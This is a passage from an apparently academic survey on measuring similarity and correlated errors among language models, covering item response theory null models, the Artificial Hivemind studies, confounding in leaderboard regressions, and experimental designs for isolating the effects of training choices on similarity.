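Whether sharing a choice makes models more alike is also a separate question from whether one option produces more uniform models than another. The second question requires comparing $P(AA)$ with $P(BB)$, and nothing cancels in that comparison. The data filter in the benchmark example had this second kind of effect, raising error consistency among the models that used it by spreading difficulty more widely.

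These formulas all describe averages over many versions, and a single case can be far from the average. Systems that took a majority vote of three of Knight and Leveson's versions were about ten times more reliable on average than single versions, but some were considerably less reliable than some single versions. This is another reason to repeat each recipe with several seeds.

### Estimating difficulty from the answers

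Researchers who study released models can't rerun the recipes many times to measure $q(x)$. They can estimate difficulty from the models' answers instead, using item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used it as a null model for language models. The probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

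$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_i t_j + d_i),$$

where $t_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, $a_i$ is how strongly success on it depends on ability, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Given these quantities, the models answer independently. Jo and colleagues fitted the equation, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 or 0), and correlated what was left between each pair of models. A positive correlation means that two models agree more than ability and difficulty can account for.

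Jo and colleagues applied this to the two public leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used to show that models' errors are correlated. HELM has 72 mostly proprietary models and 14,042 questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard has 451 mostly open-weight models and 11,994 harder questions. Jo and colleagues tried four null models on each leaderboard: the one Kim and colleagues used, the one behind CAPA, IRT with every question equally difficult, and IRT with varying difficulty. The three that ignore differences in difficulty gave large positive correlations. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

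I would not read much into the negative values themselves.

Fitting a difficulty for each question makes that question's residuals roughly cancel out across models. This pushes the average correlation slightly below zero (to about $-0.01$ with 72 models) even when the models are independent. More importantly, agreement shrinks after accounting for difficulty, so much of the agreement in earlier work could come from the same questions being easy or hard for different models.

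### The estimate depends on which models are in the sample

A second experiment by Jo and colleagues weakens that interpretation. They fitted the full IRT model to OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess correlation, although these models presumably share much of their training. Excess correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as they added other companies' models to the sample.

The researchers saw the same thing in a controlled setting, where they trained 57 small models, including 40 random forests (collections of decision trees), to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The random forests looked independent when analyzed on their own, but correlated when the sample also included other types of model and 25 artificial ones whose successes were random.

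Eckhardt and Lee's theory explains why. For a given question, runs of a single recipe fail independently, so if every model in the sample comes from one recipe, the estimated difficulty is that recipe's $q(x)$. Adjusting for difficulty then removes all correlation between the models' errors, however strongly the recipe determines which questions they get wrong. We can tell a hard question from a shared weakness only if the sample includes models that fail on other questions. Jo and colleagues conclude that the most complete monocultures are the hardest to measure.

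Statistics alone cannot settle how much agreement independent models would show. Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of agreement among any number of models, some null model accounts for all of it. With two models, the questions fall into four types: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. Within each type, every model's chance of success is exactly 0 or 1, so no variation is left to correlate, and the models are trivially independent. With $m$ models, at most $2^m$ types are needed. In the leaderboard data, Jo and colleagues also found that the leftover correlations shrank towards zero as they allowed models more separate abilities, up to 64.

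Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which sources of agreement the null model may account for. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a version of the null model with two abilities per model sorted the models into two clusters. The clusters corresponded to who had made the models, not to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues argue that a null model shouldn't account for this pattern, since the purpose of studying monoculture is to detect the effects of common origins, and they conclude that some of the excess agreement there is real. On HELM, a single ability per model, which tracked accuracy, described the models well. That could mean that the models are independent once question difficulty is accounted for, or that they are all too similar for the difference to show.

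A sensible null model for studying training choices would account for difficulty that comes from the question but not difficulty that comes from the training recipe. Human difficulty ratings are a poor way to separate the two because they don't closely match how hard questions are for models. *RIDE* (2025) compared human-based difficulty ratings of mathematics questions with IRT estimates from language models' answers and found a rank correlation of only 0.34, or 0.28 when the estimates came from Qwen models alone. Correcting for human ratings would leave most of the variation in difficulty for models, whether it came from the questions or the training recipe.

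### Open-ended text and the Artificial Hivemind

A request such as "write a metaphor about time" has no right answer, so accuracy can't supply a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported striking agreement between models on such requests. The study collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, and its main analysis covered 25 models. An embedding model turned each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content would get similar lists. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction.

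Responses from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some models produced identical phrases. Randomly paired responses from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues present that figure only as a guide to the scale, because most such pairs answer different requests and would differ even if the same model wrote both.

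Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured a more demanding baseline, the similarity between responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used responses from 43 of the original study's models and identified different ideas in two ways. When they grouped responses by their embeddings, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. When a language model labelled the ideas from the text alone, the median was 0.70 and 20% scored above 0.8. A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea.

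After this correction, same-request pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as different-idea pairs. But this doesn't establish excess agreement, because independent writers would also sometimes choose the same idea, and the different-idea baseline leaves those coincidences out. The baseline also comes from models' own writing, so it already includes any style they share on a given topic.

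Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example in the original study, in which metaphors about time fell into two clusters, rivers and weavers. Of the original models' responses, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. One metaphor dominated and the many alternatives were rare, which hardly shows that models are diverse. But rivers are also among the oldest human metaphors for time, so we can't tell from the 90.2% whether models are unusually uniform or are reproducing a common human preference.

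Neither study varied how the models were trained, and Jiang and colleagues say it remains unclear why models are similar. Some of the similarity depends on how the request is worded. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for less predictable metaphors, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

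### Human answers as a baseline

A human baseline would show how often independent writers converge on an idea, but answers that people wrote themselves are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but decided not to use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models with answers that volunteers had already written for a public dataset of conversations. The models and volunteers answered the same 390 prompts, in 13 languages. Answers from two different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for two different models and 0.857 for two answers from the same model. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the languages, but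 less alike in Basque.

The gap of 0.093 between pairs of models and pairs of people is the fairest comparison, and it suggests that some of the models' agreement exceeds the human level. But it is less well supported than the gap for a single model, which Davey and colleagues checked with two other embedding models and a measure based on shared strings of characters, including with long answers cut short. They measured similarity between different models in only one embedding space and without the check on length, even though the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. There were also only about three human answers per prompt.

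Capability also complicates this comparison. The single-model gap was larger in languages that a model translated into more accurately, partly because the smallest models sometimes produced incoherent non-English text, which made their answers look diverse.

A human baseline is less useful when the people and the models did different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from earlier literature, not from people forecasting the same events. The models' correlation also needs to be compared with what independent forecasters would show. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then two forecasters' errors can be correlated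 even when their forecasts are unrelated, because both errors include the same outcome. For example, if half the events happen and each forecaster independently picks a probability at random between 0 and 100%, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75.

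## What do comparisons of released models show about causes?

Most evidence on why models are alike comes from comparing released models. Researchers collect many models' answers to the same questions, score the similarity of every pair, and look for properties that go with a high score, such as having the same developer. This is far cheaper than training new models, and it covers models that only a large company could afford to train. However, released models usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affects their similarity.

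### Surveys of multiple-choice answers

Kim and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons, using the answers of 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on HELM. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong. They then used a linear regression to estimate how much higher this agreement is for pairs with a given property when the other properties in the regression are the same.

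| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both models err | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not recorded |
| One model's accuracy higher by one standard deviation | +1.4 points | +5.5 points |
| Both accuracies higher by one standard deviation | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

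The baseline for the last two rows is a pair of models with average accuracies. On HELM, accuracy predicts shared errors much better than a common developer does. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or an architecture is associated with a larger increase in shared errors than a one-standard-deviation rise in both accuracies. Models of similar size also agreed more. Together, these properties account for 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM but only 34% on Hugging Face. The tiny standard errors reported are probably underestimates, because the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from only 349 models.

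In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again had more correlated errors, but the estimated difference for pairs of models from the same company was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adaptations that individuals made by fine-tuning a large developer's base model. Two adaptations of one base model have the same architecture, but they also started from the same parameters and so share the same pretraining data. We therefore can't infer from the 7.6 points what would happen if two developers independently trained models with the same architecture.

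The result for accuracy also depends on which questions are counted. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues repeated the regression using only questions that at least one model got wrong, and measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer. On Hugging Face, the separate contributions of the two accuracies fell to about zero, and only their product still mattered. That regression predicts that two strong models or two weak models agree about two points more than two average ones, so agreement depends on whether the accuracies match. This doesn't refute the original trend, because the second measure falls automatically as accuracy rises. If two models make errors independently and are each 50% accurate, both are wrong on a third of the questions that at least one gets wrong. At 80% accuracy, that share is a ninth. On HELM, pairs of strong models agreed more on both measures.

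Goel and colleagues looked for the same trend with CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy. They took 130 models that had been put on the Hugging Face leaderboard by their own developers and sorted them into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers. The average rose clearly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and on MMLU-Pro it rose in all 14 subjects. Average similarity also rose when they used error consistency or CAPA with hard predictions. There was no clear trend when they used a distance between the models' full probability distributions, which doesn't adjust for accuracy.

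Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain the trend, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. But this check averaged over all levels of capability, so it doesn't show that the trend holds among equally hard questions. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan re-analyzed the two leaderboards and allowed difficulty to vary, much of the excess agreement disappeared, which is a reason to expect a weaker trend.

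Goel and colleagues also made a small comparison of two architectures, the transformer and Mamba. Most language models are transformers, which look back at earlier tokens directly, whereas a Mamba model keeps a running summary of the text. The comparison used one model of each kind from the developer of Falcon, both with about 7 billion parameters, and similarly accurate transformers from Meta and Mistral. Without post-training, the two Falcon models had a CAPA of 0.06 with each other, and the Falcon transformer had a CAPA of 0.02 to 0.04 with the outside transformers. Goel and colleagues took this to suggest that architecture may matter less than data and fine-tuning. The versions tuned to follow instructions fit that reading less well, since the Falcon transformer was more similar to the outside transformers (0.16 to 0.17) than to the Falcon Mamba model (0.11). In every case, the outside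 models were also more similar to Falcon's transformer than to its Mamba model, as we would expect if architecture did matter, but with so few models either reading is possible.

### Activations, forecasts and programs

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2026) compares models' activations instead of their answers. The study covered 43 models from ten families, with between 100 million and 14 billion parameters, including transformers, state-space models such as Mamba, and recurrent networks. Each model read about 7,700 artificial sentences with 12 known linguistic features, such as the verb and the type of relative clause. For every layer, Jalouzot and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributes to the distances between the sentences' activations. If sentences with different verbs end up far apart, for example, the verb is important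 in that layer. Two models count as similar if the same features are important at corresponding depths.

They then asked which properties best predicted these similarities. Release date was the strongest predictor, followed by model family. Parameter count, the amount of training text and the number of layers contributed less, and the class of architecture contributed little. However, each of the state-space and recurrent families contains only one class of architecture, so any effect of the class may have been attributed to the family.

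In one example, a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, was more similar to a layer of the much smaller Mamba-790M than to one of Qwen3-4B, another transformer. Shared training data could explain this, since Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, while Qwen3 is a much newer model trained on different data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that size and architecture matter little.

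*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the study of 568 forecasting questions, reports error correlations of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training barely changed the average. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architectures as explanations, but tests none of them. It could hardly have tested them with these models, which differ in all three respects to an unknown degree. Errors in forecasts of the same events are also correlated even when the forecasts themselves are unrelated, as the previous section explained.

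Generated code appears to give the opposite result on capability. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. They ran each program on $T$ tests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. Their score is the correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by $\sqrt{T-1}$, so it is 0 for independent failures and can't exceed 3 with the ten ordinary tests per problem.

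The average score was 2.04, so failures were far from independent. But stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The lowest average for any pair was 0.80, between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, reached 2.40. Programs by the same model still failed together, even when the model was strong. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that Nogueira and colleagues calculated for independent failures.

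### Why the results differ

These findings may seem to conflict more than they do, because the studies compare different things. Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy, while Nogueira and colleagues compared strong models with all the others, many of them weaker. The regression by Kim and colleagues also predicts lower agreement between models of unequal accuracy. If one model is a standard deviation above average in accuracy and the other a standard deviation below, their predicted agreement on joint errors is two to three points lower than for two average models. GPT-OSS completely solved 80% of its retained programming tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash 45%, so the pair's low score may partly reflect a difference in ability.

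The choice of problems also matters. Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 problems and removed 824 because too few programs passed even a third of the tests. This was reasonable because a problem that every model fails reveals little about different ways of failing. But the errors that strong models share may be concentrated on the hardest problems, which a multiple-choice leaderboard keeps.

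Multiple-choice questions also have few possible wrong answers. If one of them is plausible, every model that doesn't know the right answer can end up choosing it, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* explains many of the shared errors in its benchmark this way. A program can be wrong in many more ways, although Nogueira and colleagues found that different patterns of failed tests often came from the same underlying fault.

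Jalouzot and colleagues included size among their predictors, but not accuracy. Size is a poor measure of capability across several years of models, since a small recent model can outperform a large old one. Release date may therefore predict similarity partly because newer models are more capable. The study's finding that date matters more than size is compatible with the accuracy trend in the leaderboard studies.

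### Why capable models might converge

The best-known explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their activations converge on a common statistical representation of the world, even when the models have different architectures, training data or kinds of input. One argument for it is that fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Huh and colleagues also argued that larger models are more likely to find the same good solution, and that neural networks tend toward simple solutions among those that fit the data.

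Researchers have since disputed how much models converge. Gröger and colleagues recalculated the trends after correcting for the effects of width and depth on chance similarity. Scores that compare the whole arrangement of inputs, such as CKA, mostly stopped rising with model size, but nearest-neighbour overlap continued to rise. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* notes that, in Gröger and colleagues' results, models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which predicts convergence only for these local neighbourhoods. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, because matching the whole arrangement would also match the neighbourhoods.

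Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed a real trend. They show that correcting for the search over layers can by itself make the rise in CKA disappear, and conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement is still an open question. The results of Jalouzot and colleagues fit a more limited form of convergence, in which models with different architectures can be alike but models still differ by family and generation.

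Even the strong hypothesis would explain only part of what the leaderboards show. If models converge on an accurate picture of the world, they should agree on right answers, but it isn't obvious why they should also agree on wrong ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever process generated their data. For language models, that process includes human writers and their misconceptions. The forecasting study gives a hint of this. Across five topics, the three models' average bias had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, but with so few topics the result isn't statistically significant.

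Capability could also raise agreement on wrong answers more directly. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to correct than others. On a question with three wrong options, a weak model may choose any of them, while a stronger one rules out two absurd ones and chooses the third. Two strong models would then often make the same mistake even if they shared only the ability to recognise absurd options.

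Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect. Suppose the key to a four-option benchmark is wrong for 3% of the questions, and that models answer independently and choose at random among the wrong options when they err. If two models each know 60% of the answers, they give the same answer to about 36% of the questions on which both are marked wrong. If they each know 90%, that figure rises to about 73%, even though neither model makes systematic mistakes, because both models answered most of those questions correctly and the key was wrong.

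Capability can't fully explain why some models share more errors than others, though the explanations above all start from it. Tieman and Markou collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how well the answers of each pair compressed together as text files, beyond what their length and mix of characters would predict. Two answers compress well together when they repeat the same phrases and structure. After adjusting for the two models' accuracies and for similarity of meaning, pairs whose answers compressed poorly together shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks (average correlation −0.22, 95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation is modest but was negative on all ten benchmarks. Equally accurate pairs therefore differ in how many errors they share, and this difference is related to how similarly the models write. It remains unknown whether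 pretraining data, post-training or something else produced it.

### Release date, developer and lineage

To infer causes from these associations, we would need to know that pairs of models with some property are otherwise comparable to pairs without it. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that released models usually fail this requirement, and they single out calendar time as a confounder. For example, newer model families reach a given benchmark score with much less computation than older ones. This improvement may not come from their architectures, because developers also changed their training data over the same years, and there is evidence that they increasingly tuned it to resemble benchmark tasks.

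A causal graph makes the problem for similarity easier to see. In such a graph, an arrow from one item to another means that changing the first would change the second. Because similarity belongs to a pair of models, every item in this graph is a property of the pair:

- Closeness in release date has arrows to sharing an architecture, sharing training data and sharing post-training methods, because developers tend to adopt whatever is current.
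- Having the same developer has arrows to the same three items.
- So does common lineage, meaning that one model descends from the other or both descend from the same base model.
- Each of the three shared training choices has an arrow to similarity and another to the pair's capability, which has its own arrow to similarity.

Suppose we want to know whether a new kind of layer makes models more alike. In the graph, closeness in release date affects both whether two models share the layer type and whether they share training data, and shared training data affects similarity. This path links the layer type to similarity even if the layer has no effect.

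The resulting bias can be large. Suppose half the models in a survey are old and half are new, and 10% of the old ones and 90% of the new ones have the new layer. The layer has no effect on agreement, but because of their data, two models from the same period agree on 50% of their joint errors and two from different periods agree on 40%. Pairs that match on layer type come from the same period 82% of the time, compared with 18% for pairs that don't match. Matching pairs therefore agree on 48.2% of their joint errors and the others on 41.8%. A regression on layer type alone would show an effect of 6.4 points, not far below the 7.6 that Kim and colleagues found for shared architecture.

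In this example, comparing only models from the same period would remove the bias. With real models, it would remove only part of the bias, because two models that came out in the same month can have very different data. And if nearly every developer adopts a layer at about the same time, the comparison depends on a few early adopters and holdouts, which may be unusual in other ways. Jalouzot and colleagues treat release date as a proxy for many changes that they couldn't separate, including the type of attention, the way models encode word order, and the kinds of training data. Release date came first in their ranking, but a date can't itself make two models alike, so the ranking shows only that something that changed over time matters.

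Developer and lineage raise the same problem, and lineage is sometimes hidden as well. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. If two such models have a common origin, the regression still treats them as coming from different companies. It would then underestimate the effect of a shared origin, and if the models are also accurate, it would attribute some of that effect to accuracy.

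Goel and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out pairs of models from the same developer. But developers also build on one another's models. The study's list includes Nvidia's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, a smaller model derived from one that Nvidia and Mistral built together. A rule based on the developer's name would still count it as independent of Mistral's own models.

A regression can adjust for a confounder only if someone has measured it. Developers of proprietary models usually keep even the number of parameters secret, which is why the HELM regression includes neither size nor architecture. Developers of open-weight models publish their architectures but often not the mixture of their pretraining data, as König and colleagues point out. Adding more models from the same leaderboards would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the bias from these unmeasured confounders.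 Researchers also can't estimate the size of that bias from the leaderboard data, because it depends on the missing information.

Even if every recipe were public, pooling models from many families would give only an average effect, and the effect of one choice can depend on the others. For example, a data filter might make models more alike only when developers start from the same web pages. Estimating the effect for one recipe requires many models trained with similar recipes, and few families have enough of them.

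König and colleagues describe a partial remedy from a study of benchmark scores by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, who fine-tuned each released model on data relevant to the test before comparing the models. This reduces differences in how much each developer had already prepared its model for that kind of test. Researchers could do the same before measuring similarity, but they would then be measuring how alike the models are after the same extra training, rather than how alike the original training recipes made them. The extra training could itself make the models more similar.

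## What experiment isolates the effect of one training choice?

A researcher who trains the models can change one choice and keep the rest of the recipe fixed, which someone comparing released models cannot do. König and colleagues define the effect of such a change, for a particular recipe, as the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. This definition suits outcomes measured on a single model, such as a benchmark score, but similarity is measured between two models, so the definition of an effect on similarity has to refer to two recipes.

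### Sharing a choice and adopting a choice

Let $a$ and $b$ be recipes that differ in one choice, for example whether the developer filters the training data. Suppose we train one model with each recipe, using different seeds, and score their similarity on a fixed set of questions. Averaging over all the seeds we might have used gives

$$S(a,b) = E\big[s(M_a, M_b)\big],$$

where $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the models from two independent runs and $s$ is a similarity score such as CAPA. $S(a,a)$ is the same average for two independent runs of recipe $a$.

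As with joint failure rates, there are two comparisons to make. The sharing effect is how much more alike two models are when their developers make the same choice than when they make different ones:

$$\text{sharing effect} = \frac{S(a,a)+S(b,b)}{2} - S(a,b).$$

The adoption effect is how much more alike models would become if every developer switched from $a$ to $b$:

$$\text{adoption effect} = S(b,b) - S(a,a).$$

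Suppose $S(a,a)$ is 0.50, $S(b,b)$ is 0.60 and $S(a,b)$ is 0.52. The sharing effect is $(0.50 + 0.60)/2 - 0.52 = 0.03$, and the adoption effect is $0.60 - 0.50 = 0.10$. If a paper reports only "the effect of the filter on similarity", the phrase could refer to either number.

Either effect can be large when the other is close to zero. If $S(a,b)$ were 0.547 instead, the sharing effect would be only 0.003, but the adoption effect would still be 0.10. If two runs of the same recipe scored 0.55 for either recipe, and mixed pairs scored 0.45, the sharing effect would be 0.10 and the adoption effect would be zero.

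It is best to report all three averages, because the sharing effect can hide a difference between the recipes. In the original example, someone who already uses a model trained with $b$ would get a less similar second model by choosing recipe $a$ (0.52) than by choosing $b$ again (0.60). But someone who already uses a model trained with $a$ would get a slightly less similar second model by choosing $a$ again (0.50) than by choosing $b$ (0.52). The sharing effect of 0.03 is the average of these two differences, 0.08 and $-0.02$.

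Both effects are total effects, so they include any change in similarity that comes from a change in capability.

### Changing one choice

The simplest experiment is to train several models with each recipe. Five runs of each give 10 pairs that share recipe $a$, 10 that share recipe $b$, and 25 mixed pairs, which is enough to estimate the average similarity of each type of pair. Release date and developer can't confound the result, because the researcher decides which runs use which recipe.

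Keeping everything else fixed is difficult. For example, a learning rate (the size of each parameter update) that works well for one architecture may work badly for another. If a researcher uses the same rate for both, part of the measured effect may come from poor tuning. If she tunes the rate separately for each, two settings change, and the experiment measures their combined effect. Separate tuning is probably closer to what developers do when they adopt a new architecture.

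Tuning also uses compute that could go to repeated runs. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, used a single seed for each configuration and put its compute into tuning instead. That can be a sensible way to compare losses, but it can't work for similarity, because estimating $S(a,a)$ takes at least two runs of recipe $a$.

Researchers also have to decide whether the runs of $b$ should reuse the seeds of $a$. Reusing them can make a difference between recipes easier to see. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gave some 3-billion-parameter models a short stage of training on artificial sequences before training them on ordinary text. Without this stage, three seeds gave average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Adding it raised the scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gains varied less than the scores. On a grammar test,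 however, the estimated effect ranged from $-0.3$ to $+0.9$ points even with matched seeds, so a study with one seed could have reported either sign.

Using the same seeds for $a$ and $b$ can bias the estimate of the sharing effect. A run of $a$ and a run of $b$ with the same seed may start from the same parameters and read the same text in the same order, while the two runs in an $a$–$a$ pair have different seeds. If a common start makes models more alike, the same-seed pairs raise $S(a,b)$ and make the sharing effect look too small. With five shared seeds, the researcher can leave out the 5 mixed pairs with the same seed and keep the other 20.

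### The same seed can give a different start

Models with the same random seed can still start with different parameters. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, from experiments that their AI research system, Qiushi Engine, ran on small language models. The experiment removed some position-related terms from the attention mechanism, the part of the model that uses information from other tokens. It tested whether this changed the benefit of training on compact restatements of a text instead of exact repetitions.

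Both versions of the model used the same seed, but 53 of the 140 tensors (blocks of parameters) they had in common started with different values. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the program draws from that sequence as it builds each part of the model. The two versions used the numbers in a different order, so many shared parts received different ones.

The researchers then copied the starting values of the shared tensors from one version to the other. The estimated interaction between architecture and data changed from $-0.69$ to $+0.07$, with an interval that included zero. The apparent interaction had depended on the starting values. The smaller architecture still performed worse overall.

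The outcome here was task performance, but the same mistake could affect a similarity experiment. A researcher comparing two architectures should check the actual starting values of their shared parts and, if the values differ, copy them from one model to the other. When the architectures have few parts of the same shape, this isn't possible, and the experiment needs enough seeds for differences in starting values to average out.

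### Crossing two choices

The effect of one training choice can depend on the others. For example, König and colleagues cite evidence that conclusions about which training data are best can reverse when researchers change other settings. Researchers can test for this with a factorial design, in which they train models with every combination of the options for two or more choices.

Two architectures and two datasets make four recipes. Suppose several runs of each produce the following average similarities:

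| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Different architectures | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Training two models on the same data raises their similarity by 0.05 if they have the same architecture, but by only 0.01 if they don't. An experiment that varies only the data, using one architecture throughout, would find an effect of 0.05, which is too high for two companies with different architectures. The average of the two effects, 0.03, is wrong in both cases. When choices interact like this, a claim about the effect of sharing data is incomplete without a description of what else the models share.

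*PolyPythias* uses a factorial design that varies seed and model size, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. This design can show whether the seed matters more for small models than for larger ones. It can't show the effect of different data sources, because it changed the order of the data but not the sources.

The seed determines both a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated these two sources of randomness by training five models that differed only in their starting parameters, five that differed only in data order, and five that differed in both. The standard deviations of their losses were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, respectively. If the two sources had contributed independently, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Holding one source fixed may therefore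 remove little of the variation between runs, although five models per group are too few to rule out chance.

The main drawback of factorial designs is their size. Every additional choice with two options doubles the number of recipes, so five such choices require 32 recipes, or 160 runs with five seeds each. Most experiments can cross only the few choices that researchers have reason to think interact.

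### Varying how much two models share

Some training choices vary by degree, such as how many documents two training corpora share. In a controlled-overlap design, the researcher builds two equally large corpora from one source and sets the fraction of documents that appear in both. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied this fraction from 0 to 1 in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. Plotting similarity against overlap can show whether similarity rises steadily or only once most of the data are the same.

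If the researcher assigns documents at random, each corpus is a random sample of the same size from the same source, whatever the overlap. Changing the overlap therefore changes how much training data the two models share without changing how capable either one should be. Because the source stays the same, this design measures only the effect of sharing data and can't show what would happen if every developer adopted a different source.

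An overlap of zero also doesn't mean the corpora are unrelated. Two separate samples of web pages contain many of the same facts, phrases and misconceptions. The difference between full and zero overlap therefore measures the effect of sharing particular documents, but not the effect of drawing on the same web. A researcher could use unrelated sources instead, but then one corpus might be better than the other, and capability would vary again.

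### Runs within recipes

Post-trained models are affected by randomness from at least two stages, pretraining and post-training. A nested design repeats both stages by pretraining several base models with each recipe, then post-training each base model several times. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe and two post-training runs per base model, for a total of 150 models.

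The design gives three kinds of model pair: those from the same base model, those from different base models trained with the same recipe, and those from base models trained with different recipes. Suppose their average similarities are 0.80, 0.55 and 0.52. Sharing a recipe then raises similarity by $0.55-0.52$, or 0.03, and sharing the same pretraining run raises it by a further $0.80-0.55$, or 0.25.

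A team that pretrained only one base model per recipe would miss this distinction. It could repeat post-training many times to get seemingly independent models, compare 0.80 with 0.52, and report an effect of 0.28. More post-training runs would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

A single pretraining run can be quite unrepresentative. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times. They measured how closely each model's treatment of male and female pronouns followed the actual share of men and women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, even though the models were almost equally accurate on the task.

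Repeating post-training is still useful for questions about that stage. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three random seeds to measure how much their cognitive biases varied by chance, then compared pretraining and instruction data as sources of those biases.

### Ten runs make 45 pairs

Ten runs form 45 pairs but are only ten independent units. Each run belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual run affects a fifth of the pairs. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) gives an example from international relations. A change of leader in one country may alter its relations with every other country, and an analysis that treats each pair of countries as independent counts that event many times.

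A simple model shows how much this matters for the two effects. Let the similarity of runs $i$ and $j$ be

$$s_{ij} = \mu_{ij} + u_i + u_j + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the average for their two recipes, $u_i$ is how much run $i$ tends to resemble other runs in general, and $e_{ij}$ is variation specific to the pair. Suppose $u$ and $e$ both have a standard deviation of 0.02, and there are five runs of each recipe. The table compares the true standard errors with those we would calculate by treating the 45 pairs as independent.

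| | Pairs treated as independent | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption effect | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| Sharing effect | 0.010 | 0.006 |

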